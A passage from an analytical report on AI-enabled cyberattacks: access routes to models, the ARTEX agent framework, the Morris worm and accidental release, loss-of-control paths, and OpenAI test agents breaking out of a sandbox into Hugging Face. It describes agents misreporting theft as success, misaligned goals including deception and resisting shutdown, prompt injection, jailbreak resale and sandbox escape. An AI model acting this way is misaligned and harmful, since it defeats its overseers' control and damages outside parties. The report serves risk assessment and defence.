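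No test has shown that a model could run a HACCA, since the Astra models had no defenders to outlast. But Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The Zero Energy runs are therefore a lower limit on what someone could do with these models.

### Four ways to get a model

| Route | How good the model is | Who can cut off access |
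|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | About four to seven months behind the best on cyber tasks | Nobody, once the group has the files and a machine to run them on |
| Misuse a commercial service | Up to the best model on general sale, with its safeguards on | The provider |
| Use a stolen or resold account | Whatever the victim could use | The provider, or a victim who notices the bill |
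| Steal the model's files | Possibly better than anything on sale | Nobody, if the thief can run the model |

In August 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general capability. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind at hacking than at other work, though the estimates use different tests and dates.

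A lag of a few months makes little difference against a website with an old, unrepaired flaw, but a great deal against a hard target. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy, while the later GPT-6 Astra finished it every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about April and July 2027.

One recent comparison makes the gap look even smaller. Vals, a company that tests AI models, had them carry out multi-step attacks on two kinds of simulated company network. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced model for cyber work, which is available only to trusted partners, completed 81 percent. But the models were following instructions,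 and the best closed models probably lead by the most in original research of the kind that Zero Energy required.

The makers of open-weight models also learn from closed ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes an advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and so narrowing the gap. The companies allegedly used grey-market intermediaries to get round limits on who may buy access. If the agencies are right, a company that restricts its best model stops criminals from buying it and also makes it harder for other developers to copy its abilities into a model that criminals can download.

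**Commercial services.** Providers restrict the use of their models for cyberattacks through safeguards, customer checks and staged release, in which only approved users get the most capable version at first. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations in fields such as cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards therefore keep ordinary customers from using the hacking abilities available in Mythos, and a criminal who could reliably bypass them would not need approval.

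Check Point saw a model's safeguards interfere with an operator only when the operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The safeguards didn't prevent the attack, but they pushed the attacker towards weaker tools, which is most of what a single company can achieve while others offer similar models with fewer restrictions. Safeguards also don't always work. The security company CrowdStrike found that someone had used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

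Closing accounts is less effective when attackers can easily open more. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups that registered new accounts automatically, moved from one to the next and exploited free trials. Checking each customer's identity makes this harder, because an attacker needs a new plausible identity for every account.

Identity checks do little to stop a group that uses stolen accounts, because the real owners have already passed them. Google found a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. Help Net Security reports that criminals also resell access to AI models through underground shops for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Some of these models are jailbroken, meaning someone has found a way around their safeguards.

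Stolen access to AI models tends not to last. In some cases that Google's incident responders investigated, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, which an owner will probably notice. One network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the keys stopped working. That is long enough for the six-hour credential theft of spring 2026, but a campaign lasting months would need a steady supply of new keys, and something could go wrong with each replacement. Staged release also limits what a thief gets, because an ordinary customer's key doesn't give access to a model restricted to approved organisations.

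**Stealing a model's files** would be the most valuable theft, because the developer couldn't withdraw them afterwards and the thief could try to train the safeguards out of the model. It would also be the hardest, since an outsider would have to break into an AI company and copy a very large amount of data without being stopped. A group that can do that already has much of the skill it wanted the model for. A bribed or disgruntled employee is a more realistic danger. The main worry may be that a state's hackers take the files and later leak them, which would give every group the equivalent of a new open-weight model without the usual lag behind closed models.

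The second premise therefore holds for models good enough for crude attacks, but only partly for the very best ones. Model security and restrictions on customers seem to delay access by months, and the length of the delay depends largely on what the makers of open-weight models decide to publish.

### The software around the model

An agent needs software that passes the model's commands to hacking tools, keeps track of what it has tried and divides a large goal into smaller ones. Two years ago, a group would have had to write most of this itself.

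A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 as a tool for authorised testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* explains how it works. The operator states which systems to attack. One model divides the job into objectives that the software can check. "Planner" and "worker" agents pursue these objectives, and a "reporter" agent gives the operator the results. ARTEX includes tools for reconnaissance and for attacking web applications, and operators can add others.

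The engineer withdrew the original in October, after criminals began using it, but that did not stop it from spreading. By 24 November, a security company had counted more than 130 variants. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identical machines, so Censys estimated roughly 815 separate deployments. Some of these probably belong to legitimate testers, and the scan would have missed panels on private networks, so the number of attackers using ARTEX could be well below or above 815.

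The FBI concluded that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Only one of the alert's two main examples appears to involve attackers without a state behind them. They stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and CrowdStrike judges with moderate confidence that their motive was money. In the other example, attackers got access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. Microsoft attributes that attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. Storm-3358, a criminal group that Microsoft thinks operates from Cambodia, also appears to have no state behind it. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports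 that the group has used ARTEX since October against financial firms, mostly in Southeast Asia, but that Microsoft did not disclose how many of the attacks succeeded.

Sceptics can reply that a group with the right tools may still lack the tacit skill of experienced hackers, such as a sense of when a result is too good to be true. People learn this skill by practice and seldom write it down. The evidence partly supports the sceptics. Criminals made mistakes in using the first zero-day exploit they are known to have developed with AI help, and those mistakes probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw was also of limited use by itself, since it bypassed a second login check and the attacker still needed a valid password.

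An ARTEX campaign to steal cryptocurrency is an even better example. Its operator gave the agents 292 objectives. Over four days, they exchanged 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings and got into several databases. Some also reported that they had cashed out, because payment systems had replied "success" to their requests. That reply meant only that the system had accepted the request. The attacker's wallet was empty, which an experienced thief would have discovered by checking the balance.

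But this objection is weaker than it seems, because the agents did much of the technical work that once took years to learn. They even found a way to tamper with the files that a cryptocurrency service gives its customers, which nobody had told them to look for. They had no check on whether the money had arrived, but a person could add one without being a skilled hacker. AI seems to have reduced the skill needed to break into systems more than the skill needed to profit from doing so. The objection therefore applies more to thieves than to people who only want to cause disruption, since a destructive attack doesn't require a buyer or a bank account.

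### Paying for the computing and hiding it

Help Net Security reported that Google wrote in September 2026 that the cost of premium models and powerful computers was one of the main barriers for attackers. But Check Point estimated that the models used in the two-week certificate theft cost only $700 to $1,500. Both can be right, because the price depends heavily on the model.

The certificate operation processed about 36 billion tokens, so it paid between 2 and 4 cents per million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, 36 billion tokens would cost about $83,000. This comparison is rough, because a better model would probably need fewer tokens, and agents often reread the same text, which many providers bill at a discount. On RAND's scale, a single professional hacker could afford what the certificate operation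 paid, but $83,000 would require a criminal organisation's budget.

The operator spent somewhere between $230 and $500 on models for each of the three usable certificates. Low costs don't guarantee a profit, but an attacker who risks $1,500 can afford many failures before finding a campaign that works.

Some attackers run their agents at their victims' expense. The agent that Symantec caught was meant to run on other people's models while stealing passwords and mining cryptocurrency, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in a campaign Amazon's decoys recorded in October and early November, attackers stole keys to AI models and used them to pay for the agents that hunted for more keys. This comes close to Level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale,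 at which an agent's income covers its costs. The stolen keys paid for the models, but Amazon's account does not establish that they also paid for servers or that the operation could have continued without its operators.

Hiding the computing is harder than paying for it. A group can hide its requests from commercial providers by running an open-weight model itself, but the largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary computers. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers learned in training, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, while the best gaming graphics cards have around 32 gigabytes of memory. Most groups would have to use a smaller, less capable model or rent machines, which leaves payment records and lets the rental company shut the machines off.

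The objection from operational security is strongest here. Criminals have to keep their identities, servers and methods hidden throughout an operation, and the public evidence includes many who didn't. Ten ARTEX operators left their whole databases open, and so did whoever ran exploit_agent. Agents also create a new weakness, because the operator's instructions and hundreds of thousands of messages form a detailed record of the crime.

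But investigators mostly see the careless attackers, so we can't tell from these cases how many careful ones there are. Exposure also doesn't always lead to arrest. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike could say that the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money, but not who the attacker was. And a gang that replaces some of its members with agents has fewer people who could be arrested and testify against the rest. The fourth premise therefore holds for short, cheap campaigns. Whether a group could keep a larger operation hidden for months is much less certain.

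### Who would want a weapon that acts on its own

**Criminals** have a clear use for agents that work without supervision. Google's John Hultquist told Fortune (2026) that they are among those with the most to gain from AI's speed. But criminals also need to be paid, so they want to keep control of the final stage of an attack. In the JadePuffer ransomware case, the key to the victim's files was lost, which shows how an unsupervised agent can leave criminals with nothing to sell.

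They seem less concerned about the steps in between. When the first attempts in the cryptocurrency campaign brought in nothing, the operator let the agents look for more victims themselves. A criminal may therefore let agents choose the target, method and timing while insisting that the money goes to one wallet. But a criminal has little reason to want a weapon that keeps running after its operator has lost contact with it, since it would earn its maker nothing and might attract the police. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the gang responsible said that its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society, and it soon announced that it was shutting down.

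Gangs already make large sums from fraudulent emails and stolen passwords, which is a related reason to doubt that they would bother with autonomous weapons. This objection was stronger when a weapon took a team months to develop. A gang can now run ARTEX alongside its usual business for a few hundred dollars, and people use it for simple crimes such as stealing passwords. The objection still applies to investing in a HACCA, which would have to earn more than the same money spent on many crude campaigns.

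**Hacktivists** attack for a political cause and usually want people to know about it. Many deface websites or overload them until they stop working, and agents would let a few volunteers do this to far more targets. If a weapon spread beyond the intended enemy, it would embarrass them but wouldn't cost them income, as it would a gang. Some groups that present themselves as hacktivists are fronts for states. The US government linked CyberAv3ngers, which tampered with equipment at American water utilities in 2023, to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Such a group may get money and tools from a government, so its successes are poor evidence of what independent activists could do.

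Terrorist groups have the motive for destruction that criminals lack, but very little record of achieving it by computer. One of the best-known cyberattacks in the name of Islamic State took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in 2015, but France has since attributed it to Russian military intelligence. One explanation for the thin record is that these groups lacked hackers, and AI weakens that barrier. Another is that bombs and guns are more dependable and frighten people more than a computer failure does, which AI doesn't change. The record fits both explanations, so it is less reassuring now that agents can supply the missing skill.

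**State contractors** fall between state and non-state groups. A company that builds attack tools for a government has skilled staff who are paid to develop them, and it may have other customers. Google investigated a contractor that was developing a propaganda platform to run more than 100,000 fake social media accounts and planned to sell it to its own government and to foreign clients. Attack software could be sold in the same way, or a former employee could take a copy. Either way, state-level work may reach people whom no state controls.

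**Lone experimenters** may be driven by curiosity or a wish to impress their friends, rather than by money or a desire to do harm. Robert Morris was a graduate student when he released his worm in 1988. A Rutgers University student and two associates wrote Mirai, a 2016 program that spread by itself through poorly protected cameras and routers. They used it in disputes over the hosting of the video game *Minecraft*, among other things. One of them then published the code, and other people used it in larger attacks. Experimenters have no buyers to satisfy, so they lack a criminal's commercial reason to keep the weapon under control.

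The fifth premise requires only one willing group or person, so it becomes more likely to hold as more people acquire the means. Suppose 10,000 people could build a crude self-directed attacker, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so for fun in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone may well build one even if almost nobody wants to.

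### A ten-person gang and a single student

The assessment below considers whether the premises hold in December 2026 for two hypothetical builders of a crude autonomous attacker: a criminal group of ten experienced people with a few hundred thousand dollars, and a computer science student who is good at security and has $2,000 in savings.

| Premise | Ten-person criminal group | Single skilled student |
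|---|---|---|
| Capable models exist | Yes | Yes |
| Can get one | Yes, by any route except probably the theft of model files | Yes, through open-weight models or an ordinary account |
| Has the surrounding software | Yes, and can adapt it | Yes, by changing a free framework |
| Can pay for the computing | Yes, even at the price of the best models | Yes for a cheap model, for a campaign of weeks |
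| Can hide the computing | Probably, if its members are careful | Doubtful: the student's accounts and payments may lead straight back to the student |
| Would want autonomy | Yes, as long as the money still arrives | Rarely, but curiosity is enough |

The group could do this now. It would gain most from running many campaigns at once, since ten people can't personally direct attacks on hundreds of companies. The FBI said ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at a time.

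The student is closer to being able to build such a weapon than the table may suggest. A single engineer published ARTEX, so one skilled person can evidently produce such a framework, and adapting an existing copy is easier. The student is weakest at hiding from investigators, but someone who believes an experiment will stay in a closed network at home has no reason to prepare for an investigation.

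Both answers change if the aim is to build a HACCA. The student could not meet the requirements for money and hiding. The group has ten people, about as many as in RAND's OC3 category, the level at which a HACCA begins, but it would need software that could do the work of all ten for months, including the tasks they now do by hand. The group could keep doing some of those tasks itself, such as renting the servers, but then its weapon would be effective without being a HACCA.

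### From a crude attacker to a HACCA

Most of the missing pieces are operational, and one of them is stealth. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found more than 151,000 failed logins from a state-aligned group's ARTEX-assisted campaign. That many failures would make it hard to stay inside a well-defended network for months. The article also names Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for long-running espionage against telephone companies, as an ARTEX user, so even attackers who could build something better find crude tools useful for some purposes.

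Keeping an agent working reliably for weeks is probably the hardest part. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each day of making a mistake that ends the operation, such as locking itself out or alerting the victim. It would have about a 75 percent chance of lasting two weeks, but only a 16 percent chance of lasting 90 days. For an even chance of lasting 90 days, the daily risk would have to be less than 0.8 percent. The certificate thief's agents kept going for two weeks, but an operator checked on them and they faced no determined defenders.

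An attacker could compensate by running several copies. With six independent copies, the chance that at least one survives 90 days rises from 16 to about 65 percent. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a defender who discovers one may then be able to find the others. A person who checked on the operation once a day could catch many errors more cheaply, so a gang has good reason to keep someone involved even after it is no longer technically necessary.

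Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that well-resourced states still have an advantage in sophisticated, long-running operations, while AI lowers the barriers for ordinary criminals. Just Security expects that advantage to shrink, and suggests that a middling criminal gang might eventually acquire skills that only an elite unit of the US National Security Agency has today. If the present lag in open-weight models holds, criminals would get the necessary model within a year of the leading companies. Software that can run quietly and finance itself for months might take longer, because a framework like ARTEX became popular for its speed and ease of use, and few of its users have needed anything else from it.

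## How a cyber weapon gets loose by accident

People who can build an autonomous attacker can also lose control of it. The best-documented precedent is the worm that Robert Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. Programmers analyzed its code within two days, and a court later heard evidence about what Morris intended, so it is unusually clear how the result differed from his plan.

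### What Morris intended

Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), the federal appeals ruling that upheld his conviction. He meant the worm to spread across the country without drawing attention. It was supposed to use little computing time, be hard to find or read, and keep to one copy per computer. A restart would wipe it out, and computers typically restarted every week or two. The worm got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a "trusted hosts" feature that let people move between computers without a password. Morris released it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from.

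Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, declined to guess at a motive. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had fought the worm there, noted that it contained no code to damage anything, but also no means of halting its spread. Starting it took a complicated command, so Spafford thought it unlikely that anyone had launched it by mistake or had meant it to stay contained. (Spafford wrote this before the trial.)

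Cornell's commission of inquiry found that Morris probably wanted the worm to spread widely, but found no evidence that he wanted it to copy itself uncontrollably, according to the press account that comer (1989) posted as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. The commission still found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences, as Meredith (1989) reports in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*.

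### The one-in-seven rule

A new copy of the worm checked whether another was already running on the same computer. If so, one of the two was picked at random and was supposed to shut down. But Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm with a decoy that pretended to be an existing copy, so he made an exception. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, based on the decompiled program, reports that one new copy in seven skipped the check and could never be picked to shut down afterwards. The Second Circuit describes the rule a little differently, though the arithmetic is much the same. In its version, the worm copied itself every seventh time a computer answered that it already had a copy.

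Suppose copies arrive on one computer *n* times. In six arrivals out of seven, one of the two copies shuts down, and in the seventh both keep running, so the computer ends up with about 1 + *n*/7 copies. Spafford records that a single machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts to infect it between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If they had all succeeded, that machine would have been running about 33 copies by then.

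Each extra copy also attacked other computers, which made the growth feed on itself. Once the worm has reached every vulnerable computer, let *r* be the number of new copies that each running copy plants per hour, and *N* the average number of copies per computer. The exempt copies add *rN*/7 an hour. If computers restart every ten days, or 240 hours, restarts remove *N*/240 an hour. The load stays under control only if

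*r*/7 < 1/240,

which means that each copy may succeed no more than once in about 34 hours. The decompiled program had only two and a half minutes of built-in waiting per round of attacks, plus the time it spent guessing passwords. At one success every ten minutes, the number of copies would double about every 49 minutes.

Even with one exemption in 70, the copies would have doubled every eight or nine hours, far faster than restarts could clear them. For restarts to keep up at that rate of attack, Morris needed fewer than one exemption in 1,440. This calculation ignores the many attacks that failed and the overloaded computers that slowed the worm down, but it shows that he allowed far too many exemptions.

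Seeley found other causes. A copy that lost the toss could keep working for several more rounds before it shut down. New copies also inherited no record of which computers already had the worm, so they kept attacking the machine they had come from. Spafford adds that the check was least reliable on heavily loaded computers, which needed it most, because two copies could fail to make contact and then neither would shut down.

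The worm quickly overloaded the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. In Seeley's log, the machine's normal evening load, measured as the average number of jobs waiting to run, was between 0.5 and 2. The load reached 5 about half an hour after the worm arrived and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed every copy of the worm, but within about 20 minutes the load had climbed again, to 27.

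### How far it spread and how people stopped it

The number of infected computers was probably in the low thousands, below the usual figure of 6,000, which is a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review for the US Congress, the usual figure apparently came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines, which someone then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5 percent also implies fewer than 3,000.

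Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million, but the low figure must be too low, because two laboratories alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, reported combined losses of $172,500. An industry association claimed $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Most of the loss was staff time, and the worm destroyed no files.

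Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm by early Thursday, 3 November, and before 5 a.m. the Berkeley group had worked out interim steps to halt it, including a repair for the mail program it exploited. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected computers with the repaired program, because it had other ways in. By late evening, Purdue had published a simple method of preventing infection and Berkeley had posted repairs for the remaining flaws. GAO reports that most sites were clean by Friday evening, although Spafford notes that stray copies were still attacking other machines in early December.

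The worm also delayed the warnings and repairs meant to stop it. Morris had contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday. According to Seeley, the warning was stuck for almost two days behind a gateway that administrators had shut down to fight the worm. Spafford's own warning took nearly 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which made sense for each site but cut it off from the repairs.

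Officials and researchers who met on 8 November concluded that an informal circle of Unix experts had stopped the worm with almost no official help, and called for a permanent crisis centre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Communications of the ACM dates the founding to 14 November, while Spafford links the decision to a separate break-in on 29 November. DARPA (1988) announced the team on 13 December.

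Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause harm. The court ruled that the law at the time required them to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without permission, so it was no defence that the damage was accidental.

### Forms of accidental release

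A release is accidental when an attack tool spreads or acts outside its intended setting without its makers deciding to let it out. Morris's worm only partly fits this definition, because he released it on purpose but didn't intend the crowd of extra copies. In several other famous cases, the makers also launched the tool on purpose, and it then went past a limit they had set or assumed. The forms of accident differ mainly in which limit failed.

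The Morris worm escaped its maker's control by copying itself too fast, and Stuxnet did so by spreading beyond its target. Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, built it to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. By the time security researchers discovered it in 2010, it had reached computers in several other countries. It did little damage there because its destructive part ran only when it found the particular industrial equipment that the plant used.

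NotPetya had no comparable safeguard. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, launched it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, think the attackers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, yet it did severe harm around the world. It is hard to know how much of that harm was accidental, because the attackers may have misjudged how far it would spread or may not have cared. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the same tax software, so anyone who put malware in it should have expected to infect them.

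Theft or leakage is a different kind of failure, because the makers need not have launched anything. The US National Security Agency had developed powerful exploits for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and within two months two sets of attackers had built them into WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti regard such exploits, which work on widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything, as the hardest part of making a destructive worm. The leak gave that part away. WannaCry's own release was somebody's decision, so the accident in its history is the NSA's loss of the exploit. (WannaCry stopped after seven hours thanks to a kill switch, which Halstead and Righetti describe as accidental.)

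A leaked AI agent would probably be worse than a leaked exploit. Thieves have to build an attack around an exploit, and the exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix. In the case of the Shadow Brokers' leak, Microsoft had published the fix a month earlier. An agent can already run the attack, and it could look for another flaw once the old one was fixed.

Tools can also escape from tests. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built the first programs called worms around 1980 to do useful work on idle computers. They left a small one running overnight and came back to find dozens of machines crashed. The worm was confined to their own network, and they had built in a command to stop every copy. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which was more serious because the model reached another company's servers.

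Finally, a third party can capture a tool that is already in use. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had taken over infrastructure belonging to Iranian hackers and used it to reach their victims. The Iranians had chosen to launch their own operation, but not Turla's. A hijacker who takes over an agent might get a capable assistant that follows new orders, as well as the access that a fixed program would provide.

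An attack that goes where the attacker sent it but has consequences the attacker didn't foresee is a different problem from accidental release. In 2021, criminals put ransomware on Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company shut down its own pipeline as a precaution. The fuel shortages and political reaction apparently surprised the gang, but the ransomware hadn't escaped. To avoid these consequences, the gang would have needed a better understanding of its victim, rather than the better containment that could have prevented the Xerox accident.

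### Three paths to loss of control

Operators lose control of a tool when they can no longer direct it, change it or shut it down. This can happen even if the tool never leaves the laboratory, and a tool can get out while they still control it. Morris could not control his worm from the start because it had no way to receive orders. An AI agent often has a command channel, so its operators have some control to lose. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's work on HACCAs describes three ways they could lose it.

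An agent may have **misaligned goals**, pursuing something other than what its operator wanted because of a flaw in its design or a tendency that emerged in training. The institute gives the example of a system that is built to disrupt a foreign military network but spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. In the mildest version, which is already common, an agent pursues a measurable stand-in for its real goal. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign did roughly this when they reported money as stolen whenever a payment system replied "success". More serious versions include deceiving the operator and resisting shutdown, which researchers have observed in experiments. The institute acknowledges the dispute over how likely such behaviour is to arise by itself in ordinary training.

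Adversaries may manipulate an agent by tampering with what it reads, its memory or the messages it exchanges with other agents. In the institute's example, a hostile state gets into an agent's command channel and turns the agent against its operator's systems. There is better evidence for this path than for misaligned goals, because researchers have repeatedly shown that hidden instructions in ordinary-looking text can redirect agents and that people can plant concealed triggers in models. Attack agents are especially vulnerable because they have to read files and replies from enemy computers. Caution can reduce this weakness but not remove it, since an agent that ignored everything its victim might have written could hardly break in.

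**Failures among interacting agents.** Every agent in a group may work as designed while the group does something that nobody wanted. The institute compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In its cyber example, several agents attack overlapping networks and cause outages in allied countries. No public case involves AI attack agents on that scale, but the Morris worm failed in a similar way. Most of its copies followed their instructions correctly, but together they overloaded computers because thousands of them kept attacking machines that other copies already occupied.

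These paths can combine. If a defender tricks one agent into recording false information in a memory that a hundred others share, manipulating that one agent can make the whole group fail. Some operators might also make losing control more likely by giving their agents authority to ignore suspicious orders.

The institute does not think loss of control is likely with early HACCAs. A runaway system would have to support itself and keep to its own aims while several parties tried to tamper with it or shut it down. A shorter loss of control requires much less. Morris's worm did its damage in two days by using the computers it infected, without supporting itself.

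### Testing the comparison with Morris

Morris's specific mistake was to misjudge what thousands of copies of his program would do, when a single copy would have been tolerable. People now apply his story to AI agents quite freely. A post on the blog Unmitigated Risk calls the parallels "striking" because Morris never meant to crash 6,000 machines and today's developers don't set out to build systems that bypass safety controls. That comparison is so broad that it fits almost any software that surprises its maker.

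Someone building an AI agent could make a similar mistake. Federal officials told Spafford that Cornell's records showed early versions of the worm being tested on campus machines. Such a test could not have revealed how often copies would meet on a national network. A small test of an AI agent can likewise miss rare errors. Suppose an agent obeys a limit, such as a list of forbidden networks, in 999 decisions out of 1,000. A test of 50 such decisions has a 95 percent chance of showing no breach. A thousand copies that each make 100 such decisions a day would together breach the limit about 100 times daily.

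Morris had a workable way to limit his worm, but he weakened it with the one-in-seven rule to keep defenders from using it against him. The builder of an attack agent faces the same trade-off. A stop command helps if something goes wrong, but a defender who discovers it can use it too, so the builder has a reason to leave it out.

Writing the worm did not require exceptional talent either. The Cornell commission thought many students, including undergraduates, could have written it, especially if they already knew of the flaws it exploited. The student with $2,000 and a free attack framework is in much the same position today.

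The network of 1988 was very different, though. About three-quarters of its computers ran some version of Unix, and the worm worked on just two makes of machine that ran the Berkeley variety. Users mostly knew one another, and William Scherlis, who helped to coordinate DARPA's response, told Communications of the ACM that "doors were often left unlocked". A program with a few fixed tricks would not spread as far on today's more varied and better-guarded internet unless it had an exploit as good as the NSA's. An agent depends less on uniformity, because it can try something different on each computer. The internet's few experts could once coordinate a defence by telephone and mailing list, whereas the article counts 313 response teams in 68 countries, with formal arrangements for sharing information. That is a great improvement, but these teams also have far more victims to reach.

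Large AI models are slow to copy, which helps defenders. The decompiled Morris worm came to about 3,200 lines of code, small enough for even the slow links of 1988 to carry. A 500-gigabyte model would take more than an hour to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and most computers couldn't run it. It is therefore implausible that self-contained agents with models of that size would spread as quickly as the Morris worm did. But a small program that sends queries to a model elsewhere, or a worm that carries a much smaller model, might still spread quickly.

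The hardest difference to assess is that an agent can respond to what it finds. Morris's worm could not detect that it was overloading the computers it ran on. An agent could check the load on a machine, conclude that another copy would attract attention and decide not to make one, especially if it had been told to stay hidden. Such an agent might have avoided the 1988 accident. But an agent could also make mistakes that nobody wrote into the program, such as treating a limit as an obstacle to its task or deciding that a hospital's server was a convenient route to its real target.

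This would also make the cleanup harder. In 1988 many people feared that the worm had secretly altered their files, and some sites were still offline more than three weeks later. The decompiled code gave them good reason to be reassured, because every copy followed the same instructions, and those instructions did not delete or change existing files. Investigators who captured an AI agent could study its model and instructions and still not know what it had done on a particular computer. They would need records from that machine, and an agent trying to avoid detection might have erased them.

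## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. It is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company by accident. Both companies published detailed reconstructions, and three outside researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The event was much larger than in the first reports, which described one or two models escaping to look up the answers to an exercise.

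### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities. Each task gives the agent software with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI left out many of its usual protections to measure the models' full abilities, according to its technical report. No filter blocked dangerous requests, and no second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

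The agents in the attack ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, which ran with reduced safeguards in the test. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95 percent of the agents ran on the research model. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

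For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced the right flag, and some of these tasks are probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 percent of tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than the 198 unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes found the right flag without using the specified flaw.

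The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software.

### Seven weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent communicating with others, and some unauthorised internet access |
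| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service. OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
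| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

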